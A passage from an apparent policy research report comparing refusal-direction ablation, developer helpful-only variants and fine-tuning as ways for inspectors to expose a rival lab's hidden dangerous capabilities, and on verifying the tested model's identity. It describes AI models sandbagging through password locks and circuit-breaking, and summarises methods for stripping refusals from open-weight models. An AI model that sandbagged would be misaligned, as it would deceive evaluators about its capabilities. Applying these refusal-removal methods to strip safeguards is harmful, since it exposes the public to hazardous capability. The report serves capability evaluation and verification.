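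*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, June 2026) tested on five open-weight chat models whether removing more refusal directions works better. The method was iterative nullspace projection, which trains a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats the process. This consistently suppressed refusals less than changes based on the simple difference of averages. A variant called counterfactual flipping, which pushes activations to the harmless side, was competitive with ablation.

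Nullspace projection gathered the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. Using only the leading directions kept most of the suppression of refusals and left the model almost as good at predicting ordinary text, so an inspector could accept some loss of compliance to damage the model less.

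The largest of these experiments is by Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, a preprint from the company Continuum AI. They ablated the refusal direction in GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest model in the original study. Refusal rates fell by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven benchmarks of harmful requests, with no detected change in capability. Removing a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction had no effect, so the drop in refusals did not come from a general disturbance to the model.

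Some refusals of violent, sexual and hateful requests survived every edit that Shi and colleagues tried, even when they removed up to 12 dimensions fitted to those categories. This may matter little to an inspector who is mainly interested in weapons and cyber attacks. More worryingly, they found that a conventional implementation of ablation missed most of the parts of this model that contribute to refusal, and gave no warning. It lowered their measure of refusal by 0.066, while the complete edit lowered it by 0.776. An inspector who didn't count the remaining refusals could wrongly conclude that the edit had worked.

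### Recognising harm without refusing

The averages usually come from harmful and harmless requests, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that the model represents the two separately. At the end of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Slightly later, just before the answer, they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match. In a task designed to separate them, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's reply, which is causal evidence that the model uses the two differently.

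A model that no longer refuses may therefore still represent a request as dangerous. One benefit for an inspector is that the edit can suppress the refusal without erasing the model's knowledge of the subject. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that removing the direction made refusal less likely on open-ended questions about hazardous topics, but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions on the same material.

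But a model that still recognizes harm after its refusals are removed could also respond to it in some other way, such as by making deliberate errors if its laboratory had trained it to. The abliterated Qwen model's slanted answers are consistent with this, although nobody has traced them to a separate representation of harm.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can decide to refuse at many points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models. The researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five answers from each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same chain, so the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses. In one small model trained to imitate a larger one,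 a slight change to the first sentence of the reasoning could reverse the decision to refuse or comply. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy, the decision formed more gradually.

Ablation made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than with chat models that answer without reasoning first. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms, a much larger drop than Arditi and colleagues found on ordinary chat models. Most frontier models now reason before they answer, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test any proprietary model.

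Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the reasoning and the activations interact in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They used steering instead of ablation, subtracting the same multiple of the refusal direction regardless of how far the activation extends in that direction.

| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
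|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | Off | 0% |
| Original, written without steering | On | 39% |
| None | On | 70% |
| New, written under steering | On | 94% |
| New, written under steering | Off | 48% |

A chain of thought that leans towards refusal can largely undo the edit, because the model's answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Reasoning written under steering makes refusal less likely, and some of this effect remains after the steering stops. These results come from one small model and a related technique, but they suggest that an inspector should keep the edit on throughout a task. An agent that works for hours uses much of its own earlier text as input, so a passage written without the edit could bring the refusals back.

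Yang and colleagues also found that refusals by reasoning models are harder to count. On 50 responses they had labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a classifier model caught 84%. An inspector who relied on the phrase search would overestimate how well the edit had worked.

### Training that makes refusals harder to remove

Ablation works well when the model's refusals resemble each other. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training models to resist it with longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. Ablation lowered the trained models' refusal scores from 100% to only 92.7% for Llama 2 7B, 90.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and 96.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 59.6 to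 54.4, so an inspector would be testing a less capable model that still refused nearly everything.

Varying just the opening words has a similar effect. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), ablation cut the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in a model trained with 8 different openings, and by at most 37.5 points in one trained with 16. The models were most vulnerable when they had just learned to refuse, and became less vulnerable as training continued.

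*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses ablation during training. In each round, the researchers find the model's current refusal direction, block it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. The model has to develop a new refusal mechanism each time, so an inspector who removed one would leave the others in place. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a further defence, making the refusal direction inseparable, and includes a table of earlier defences against ablation.

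There is no sign yet that ordinary models are all becoming resistant to abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that abliteration is "not uniformly" getting harder.

Researchers designed these defences to protect the public from people who remove safety training from open-weight models. A rival laboratory could adopt one for the same stated reason, and the inspector would have trouble objecting. The defence would hardly inconvenience the laboratory's own government, since the laboratory could still train the refusals away. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 and cut its refusal rate to about 1%, though that model had no special defence. The inspector would at least know that the edit had failed, because the model would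 keep refusing. The inspector could then ask for a helpful-only variant or permission to fine-tune.

### Running the edit on the developer's machines

These studies used open-weight models. A rival laboratory would keep its weights on its own machines, so an inspector would need access to the activations through an interface the laboratory hosts. The interface would first have to run the inspector's sample requests and read the activations. Since the formula needs only the two averages, the laboratory's machines could compute r and return nothing else, which would limit what the inspector learns from the activations.

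The interface would also have to write changed activations back while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token, before the next part of the model uses the result. An 80-layer model writing 10,000 tokens would need at least 800,000 subtractions, one after another. Each subtraction takes little computation, but sending every activation to the inspector's computer and back would add about 11 hours of delay if each round trip took a twentieth of a second. The edit therefore has to run next to the model, on the laboratory's hardware, and the inspector needs a way to confirm that the host applied it.

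During long tasks, the edit has to stay on while the model reasons, calls software tools, reads their output and resumes after an interruption. Models also reuse stored intermediate results from earlier tokens, so if the host computed some of these before switching the edit on, later tokens would still draw on unedited activations. The interface should offer the same tools, speed and maximum text length as the production service, because otherwise the edited model could fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability.

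Working systems already provide much of this for open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools built for academic research. NNsight is a programming library in which a researcher specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and which values to write back, which are the operations ablation needs. The library sends a compact description of the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that hosts the models. NDIF carries out the instructions as part of the model's own computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

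An older system, Petals, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers. It sends activations back to the user for custom edits, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues criticise the overhead of those transfers. NDIF avoids most of that overhead by running the experiment on the machines that host the model.

The largest model that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name for NDIF is Llama 3.1 405B, which is split across several machines, so size is probably not the main obstacle to remote ablation. Most research on model internals has used far weaker models, however. In their survey of 184 papers, about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU.

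None of these studies applies ablation to a closed frontier model through a hosted interface. Shi and colleagues had the weights of their 320-billion-parameter model, and NDIF's users work with models that are already public. A laboratory could build on this work to offer hosted activation access, but it would need a much narrower interface than NNsight, which lets users read gradients and change weights.

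## Which method exposes more of the hidden capability

Suppressing refusals raises a model's score only if the model can do the tasks it used to refuse. Let r be the share of tasks the model refuses and q its success rate on the tasks it attempts. If refusals count as failures, the score is

S = (1 − r)q

For example, with r = 0.6 and q = 0.75, S = 0.30. A helpful-only variant and refusal-direction ablation both aim to reduce r to zero. But q may also fall, either because the refused tasks are harder than the others or because the training or the edit has damaged the model. If r fell to zero and q to 0.25, the model would comply with every request, but S would drop to 0.25.

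After either method, a model may score low because it still refuses some tasks, the intervention damaged it, it lacks the knowledge, or it is sandbagging. Both methods reduce refusals, though a well-made variant probably removes more than ablation. Neither reliably restores knowledge the developer has removed or stops sandbagging. For those problems, an inspector usually has to fine-tune the model.

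### A comparison on small models

Isaac and Gervais (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Ablating Safety*. They tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 60 prompts: 30 defensive security tasks, 20 harmless general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. The security tasks included repairing vulnerable code, analysing patches and classifying vulnerabilities. For fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives averages over the three models.

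| Version of the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal dimensions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
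| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned to suppress refusals | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Ablation raised the security score by only 0.04, but there were few refusals to remove. Together, the three unedited models refused about 15 of 90 security tasks. Ablation reduced that to about 10, and so did removing a random direction. If refusals scored zero, turning every refusal into a perfect answer would have raised the average by only 0.17, from 0.46 to 0.63.

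Fine-tuning on security tasks raised the score to 0.87, so at least 0.24 of its gain must have come from tasks that the models already attempted but did badly. In the formula, fine-tuning raised q from 0.55 to 0.87, while ablation raised it only to 0.56.

The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning exposed this ability or taught it. The fine-tuned models trained on 240 synthetic examples of authorised security work, and a program scored their answers against a rubric, so they may have learned mainly what a good answer should look like. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.88, which suggests that practice at answering helped by itself. Isaac and Gervais also ran four code-repair tasks and used a program to test whether each repair worked. The unedited model and the one with a single direction removed each passed one task. The fine-tuned models passed two,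 as did the model with four dimensions removed. The large advantage of fine-tuning did not appear on these tasks, though four are too few to rank the methods.

The effect of ablation also varied between experiments. In a pilot with 26 prompts, it lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models, from 0.51 to 0.39, from 0.60 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.53. In the main experiment, it raised the score of the middle model (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.53 to 0.59 and that of the largest from 0.39 to 0.54, while the smallest model's score fell by about 0.09, judging from the averages. When Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on the middle model with three random seeds, it scored 0.47 after ablation and 0.88 after fine-tuning on security tasks. The gap between the two methods therefore seems reliable for these tasks, but it is unclear whether ablation helped at all.

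On the misuse requests, however, the unedited models answered about 3 of 30, the models fine-tuned to suppress refusals about 4, and the models with the refusal direction removed about 14. Isaac and Gervais treat these answers as a drawback, because they want a model that helps only with authorised work. An inspector testing for dangerous capabilities wants the model to answer such requests. Fine-tuning on legitimate security work removed the refusals on that kind of work and left most of the others in place, so a laboratory could supply a variant that complies with routine security tasks but still refuses the dangerous requests the inspector needs to test. Ablation removed more of those remaining refusals, but only in its single-direction form.

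Isaac and Gervais do not claim that their results apply to frontier models, and there are good reasons for caution. A model with 3 billion parameters has little dangerous capability for either method to expose. A frontier model would probably refuse far more of the tasks in a weapons test, so both methods would have more capability to recover. Its developer would also have trained it heavily on difficult tasks already, so a short course of fine-tuning could add less. Shi and colleagues used ablation to reduce refusals in a 320-billion-parameter model and detected no loss of general capability, but they did not measure how well the model then performed on dangerous tasks.

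### Refusals and damage in larger models

OpenAI made a helpful-only variant of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing the original. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with slight tuning it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ablation has come close to these results on some chat models, but it is less reliable on models that reason before answering and does more damage to them.

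Removing refusals with a helpful-only variant is indispensable for some tests but makes almost no difference on others. On Gryphon Free Response, which asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused. This was the only one of Wallace and colleagues' four in-house biology tests with substantial refusal rates, since the others mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

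Fine-tuning for compliance can also make a model much less capable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, measured how easily nine kinds of tampering made 21 open-weight models answer harmful requests. They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and normally accepted only settings where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When they dropped that limit and chose the setting that gave the most harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

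A model damaged in this way would look fully compliant but score badly on any demanding task. A count of refusals would not reveal the damage. The measure of harmfulness was StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing it is, so a fluent but wrong answer can do well on it.

With the limit in place, ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave average StrongREJECT scores of 0.81 to 0.82, and the most effective method gave 0.84. Hossain and colleagues tested only one method that works on the model's internal representations at run time. It makes an optimised change to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input text, and it had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This result is only weak evidence about an inspector's edit, because the method is not refusal-direction ablation.

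*TAMPERBENCH* tested 21 models, including one trained with ReFAT, a defence that simulates refusal ablation during training. All 21 scored above 0.74 under at least one method while keeping most of their general ability. Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. If a defence blocks an inspector's edit, fine-tuning will probably still remove the refusals.

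### Knowledge removed or never learned

A developer can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. The model then appears not to know the material and doesn't refuse, so neither method has any refusal to remove.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether unlearned knowledge is gone from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at several stages. Including one model from an earlier study, they had 65 to test. They then tried 11 ways to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the input, by searching for prompts that brought out the right answers. Six tampered with the model: two perturbed its embeddings or activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it,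 in one case on harmless text only.

The table gives the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
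| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Prompts recovered little of the lost score, while tampering restored most of it for nearly every method. The exception was tamper attack resistance, which had damaged the model so badly that its text was often not fluent.

The tampering seems to have exposed old knowledge more than it taught new knowledge. The same training raised the original model's score by only 0.01, so it added almost nothing to a model that still had the knowledge. The tampering also worked very fast, never taking more than 16 weight updates and 128 examples. A single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Isaac and Gervais's experiment lacks a control like the original model, because its fine-tuned models had no version with known full ability to compare against.

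Che and colleagues also examined how well tampering predicts what hostile users could achieve with prompts alone. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text recovered less, but their success correlated with that of prompt attacks. In one comparison, adding tampering results to a statistical model raised the correlation between its predictions and the results of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

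Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what someone might extract with an undiscovered prompt, but not an upper limit on what a state could achieve by training the model further. All 65 models also came from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and refusal-direction ablation was not among the six tampering attacks. A comparable experiment used nine models that developers or hobbyists had fine-tuned, eight of them for robust refusal. Fine-tuning attacks were again stronger than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

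Whether a helpful-only variant contains the unlearned knowledge depends on how the laboratory made it. If the laboratory started from a copy of the weights saved before unlearning, the knowledge would still be there. If it trained the finished model to comply, the knowledge could stay suppressed, and an inspector who saw no refusals would have little reason to suspect that anything was hidden. An inspector who uses ablation has only the finished model to work on, not the earlier copy.

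Some models never learned the material, because the developer filtered it out of the original training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained refusals out of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no visible effect. More thorough filtering might leave no hidden knowledge to expose. An inspector could still teach the model some of the material through fine-tuning, but the resulting score would partly reflect that training rather than hidden ability. The score would still be useful for assessing a state that can do the same training.

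### Recovering deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers study sandbagging by hiding an ability whose size they know and then trying to get it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the model shows its full ability. The success of an attempt to recover the ability without the password is

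recovery = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, an attempt to unlock it that raises the score to 65% has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or three quarters of the hidden ability.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, where answers are long. On MMLU it took a few hundred, probably because the correct letter in a multiple-choice question carries little information. Recovery was lower when the answers came from a weak model and often contained errors. This could seriously limit an inspector whose experts know less than the model.

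When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could tell right answers from wrong ones, they used reinforcement learning. This usually recovered most of the model's programming ability but worked poorly in mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the rest. A laboratory that hid only its model's weapons knowledge could therefore let an inspector fine-tune on ordinary chemistry without exposing much. Greenblatt and colleagues did not model a developer who works to defeat fine-tuning, although they mention that laboratories could deceive auditors and compare this to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. In a toy experiment,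 models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on locked models. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study but steering the activations could not, and only fine-tuning worked on programming. They argue that steering failed because it used the wrong kind of edit.

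Their own edit resembles ablation but uses a different direction and a different target value. They compare a model's activations when it performs honestly with its activations when it sandbags, and take the normalised difference between the averages as a direction v. Then they change each activation h to

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

where t is the average extent of the honest activations along v. With t = 0, the formula becomes ordinary ablation applied to a sandbagging direction instead of a refusal direction.

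Whether the edit works can depend on t, the value it sets along v. In one Qwen model, sandbagging activations were at −28 along v and honest ones at +68, a difference of 96. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 61% of the way, to about 31, and then rose sharply. Setting t to zero moves them only 29% of the way, well short of that point.

Le and colleagues tested 11 locked models on school science questions. The table gives the percentage of the hidden ability recovered for five of them, averaged over several training runs. Values above 100 mean the model scored higher than it did with its password.

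| Model | Fine-tuning | Edit to the honest value | Edit to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 102 | 98 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 101 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92 | 96 | 68 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 94 | 6 |

The edit to the honest value recovered 94–101% on all 11 models, about as much as fine-tuning did. The edit to zero recovered 6–101%, and Le and colleagues found no good way to predict which models it would work on. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, their method recovered 99% and 94% on two Mistral models but 44% on a Gemma model. On programming tasks, it recovered 92–105% on three specialised coding models and 39% on a general one.

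These figures depend on having examples of the model behaving honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging activations were enough, but the researchers had the password and could produce as many pairs as they wanted. In an inspection, only the laboratory would have the password. When the researchers didn't use it, the method recovered about 28% of the hidden knowledge on WMDP.

The honest examples need not be on a dangerous subject. A direction computed from school science recovered hidden biology knowledge when the model was sandbagging on both. But a direction computed from one kind of sandbagging did not transfer reliably to another. When Le and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly and used the resulting direction on a password-locked model, they recovered almost nothing. So an inspector couldn't tell the production model to underperform, measure the direction and use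 it against sandbagging that the laboratory had trained in. A refusal direction seems even less likely to work, though Le and colleagues did not test one.

Circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its activations from their normal course on chosen requests, blocked almost all recovery of the hidden capability in one study. When Le and colleagues added it to a password lock, their edit recovered −11%, meaning that the model did slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The password still restored the ability, so the model had not lost it. In contrast, Che and colleagues found that representation rerouting, the same technique, lost most of its effect after a few steps of fine-tuning. The two studies used different locks and training data, so it remains uncertain how well circuit-breaking would protect a capability that a laboratory wanted to hide.

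Le and colleagues' tests on a released circuit-broken model also show that a multiple-choice score can overstate how much hidden ability an edit recovers. Their edit seemed to recover 89% of it when the model only had to choose a letter. When the model had to write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%.

### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise

In the studies of locked models, the researchers already knew that the model was sandbagging, but an inspector would not. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a more realistic contest at the UK AI Security Institute, with partners from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models.

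In the first phase, the investigating team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model called Cedar, which had learned to imitate a real weaker model and left no suspicious traces in its answers. It also flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. One of these was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The team expected better answers from a model of that apparent size and took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

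Reading the models' activations worked better than reading their answers. The investigators trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave clearly higher readings for Cedar on many tests. But the other team had taught some models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that also triggered the probes. The probes failed on Oak, the other sandbagging model, and the investigators did not trust the readings enough to rely on them.

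In the second phase, the investigators were allowed to fine-tune the models. They trained each one on a stronger model's correct answer to a single test question. This fully restored Cedar's performance and revealed that it had been sandbagging. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak's one affected task, a set of computer hacking challenges. A later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

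The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning added much more than the sandbagging had taken away. Some honest models improved too, by 10 points in one case. On noughts and crosses, most reached nearly 100% because they could repeat the winning moves from the example. A rise after fine-tuning therefore shows that the model can do better than it did, but not that anyone had hidden the ability. That is enough for an inspector who only needs to know how dangerous the model could become, but not for one who wants to accuse the laboratory of cheating.

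The most important result for helpful-only variants is that anti-refusal training, the basic method for making them, did not improve performance when the investigators tried it on the sandbagging models. These models gave wrong answers rather than refusing, and training them to comply did not correct this. Taylor and colleagues even suggest that anti-refusal training could accidentally cause sandbagging, if it eliminates open refusals but the model still underperforms in less obvious ways. Training on a different task from the one under test helped against a model that sandbagged broadly but not against one that did so selectively, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding about subjects that were never locked.

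Both sandbagging models came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to. The exercise still closely resembles an inspection between rivals, because one team deliberately trained models to fool the investigators.

### What further training adds to a helpful-only model

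A helpful-only variant shows what the model can do when it complies. A state with the weights could go further and train the model for a specific purpose. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the difference such training makes for gpt-oss by imitating an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

For biology, OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and used reinforcement learning to train it to browse the web and answer specialist questions, including a synthetic set on finding errors in laboratory protocols. This training included the anti-refusal data, so the model lost its refusals and gained skill in the same run. For cyber security, OpenAI trained the model on hacking competitions.

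Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, which Wallace and colleagues attribute partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability. The model went from refusing most questions on Gryphon Free Response to outscoring human experts. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to target that weakness. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts at each question did not raise scores further.

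Wallace and colleagues also compared the trained model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. On their in-house biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher on one and lower on the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even this training did not bring gpt-oss to the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyber security.

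These results suggest that a good helpful-only variant can come fairly close to showing a model's full dangerous capabilities if the developer has already trained the model thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains for that reason. A laboratory that wanted a low score could stop training early, submit the unfinished model with a genuine helpful-only variant, and finish training after the inspectors left. The study also covers only one model, from 2025, and the company that tested it was deciding whether to release it.

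### What each method can recover

The table sets the two methods beside fine-tuning by the inspector, which neither of them includes.

| Cause of a low score | Developer's helpful-only variant | Refusal-direction ablation | Fine-tuning by the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining refusals | Can remove nearly all, if the laboratory trains it well | Removes most in many open-weight models, fewer in reasoning models and those with defences | Removes most, even in models with defences |
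| Damage from the intervention | The laboratory can repair it but has little reason to | Small in chat models, larger in reasoning models; the inspector can switch the edit off to check | Can be severe if the inspector trains only for compliance |
| Removed knowledge | Present only if the laboratory starts from a copy that still has it | No evidence of recovery | Usually recovered within a few updates |
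| Knowledge never learned | Absent | Absent | Can teach some of it |
| Sandbagging | Anti-refusal training did not help | Untested with a refusal direction; a sandbagging direction needs honest examples | Often recovered with one correct example; circuit-breaking may prevent it |

When ordinary refusals hide a capability, a well-made helpful-only variant is likely to expose more of it than refusal ablation, especially in a reasoning model on long tasks. If the developer makes the variant badly, ablation exposes more, because it starts from the production model with its skills intact. When knowledge has been removed or the model is sandbagging, either method can produce a model that answers every question but scores far below its ability.

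Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the inspector's own data as a shallower form of access than editing activations. Yet a laboratory that offered activation access without fine-tuning would leave out the more effective tool against sandbagging. The inspector would need correct examples of the dangerous tasks, since examples from a safe subject may leave a selective lock in place. Some of those examples would be hazardous to write down, and the inspector would have to give them to the rival laboratory that hosts the model.

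## Proving that the tested model is the declared model

A capability score helps an inspector only if it comes from the model the rival state actually uses. A laboratory that wanted a low score could answer the inspector's requests with a weaker model, make the helpful-only variant from an older release, or leave its best model out of the declaration. Current practice offers little protection against this because, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outside evaluations rely almost entirely on trust that the developer is not acting as an adversary.

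### What the inspector has to establish

The inspector may need evidence for three separate claims about identity: service, descent and disclosure.

| Claim | What has to be true | How a laboratory could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The machine that answers the inspector runs the declared weights on every request | Send the dangerous requests to a weaker model |
| Descent | The laboratory made the helpful-only variant from the production model and changed only its refusals | Make the variant from last year's model |
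| Disclosure | The declared model is the one in use, and the laboratory has no stronger one that it has not declared | Keep a stronger model for the government |

An inspector who tests a helpful-only variant needs all three. Editing the production model makes it unnecessary to prove descent, because the inspector works on the declared model itself and there is no second set of weights. The inspector also knows exactly what the edit removes.

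Even if the inspector edits the model, the laboratory could substitute a weaker model for the declared one or keep a stronger model undisclosed elsewhere. The inspector would also need to verify that the host really applied the edit.

### Tracing a variant to the production model

The simplest test of identity compares two models' weight files bit by bit. Every helpful-only variant fails this test, because training a model to comply changes its weights. Statistical tests that compare two models' answers have the same problem, because the variant answers requests that the production model refuses. The inspector therefore has to find out whether the models differ only in what they refuse.

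Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could keep cryptographically secured audit trails, which record every version of a model in a way that is hard to falsify. A trail could show whether one model was derived from another with only a few changes. Scher and Thiergart were addressing a related problem. Developers often modify a model between its outside tests and its release, and a trail could limit how much they change it.

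However, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single weight update often restored much of a model's unlearned knowledge. A laboratory could probably find a similarly small change that lowers a score. The inspector therefore needs evidence about what the change does, and can look for it in three ways.

The easiest check is to compare the tested and declared models' scores on harmless tasks. If both models attempt 1,000 tasks and score about 80%, their scores can differ by 3 or 4 percentage points by chance alone. The comparison would therefore expose a much weaker substitute but might miss a slightly weaker one.

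Equal scores are also weak evidence that two models share an origin. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open-weight models with quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 on the MMLU exam and its quantized copy scored 77.8. On the GPQA science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.2 against 29.6. The copies did descend from the originals, but the scores could not have shown this, because an unrelated model of similar ability might have matched them too. Harmless tasks also cannot reveal errors that occur only on weapons questions.

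A trusted third party could instead compare the weights directly, by subtracting the production model's from the variant's:

D = θ(variant) − θ(production)

If the laboratory used low-rank adaptation, D has a recognisable pattern. Each table of weights that the training adapted changes by the product of two much smaller tables, and the other tables do not change. After ordinary fine-tuning, nearly every weight may differ, but usually by very little. Two models trained separately from different random starting points would not have such similar weights, so a small D is good evidence that the two models share an origin.

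The comparison is less conclusive when the substitute is closely related to the declared model. If a laboratory builds several releases on the same base model, a variant of an older release would also be fairly close to the current production model. D also does not reliably show which abilities the training changed. The comparison could therefore show that a variant came from the right model family without showing whether training removed its knowledge of pathogens.

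Re-running the fine-tuning gives the strongest evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a general procedure for checking how a developer trained a model. The developer declares its training code, data and a series of checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the resulting weights approximately match the declared ones.

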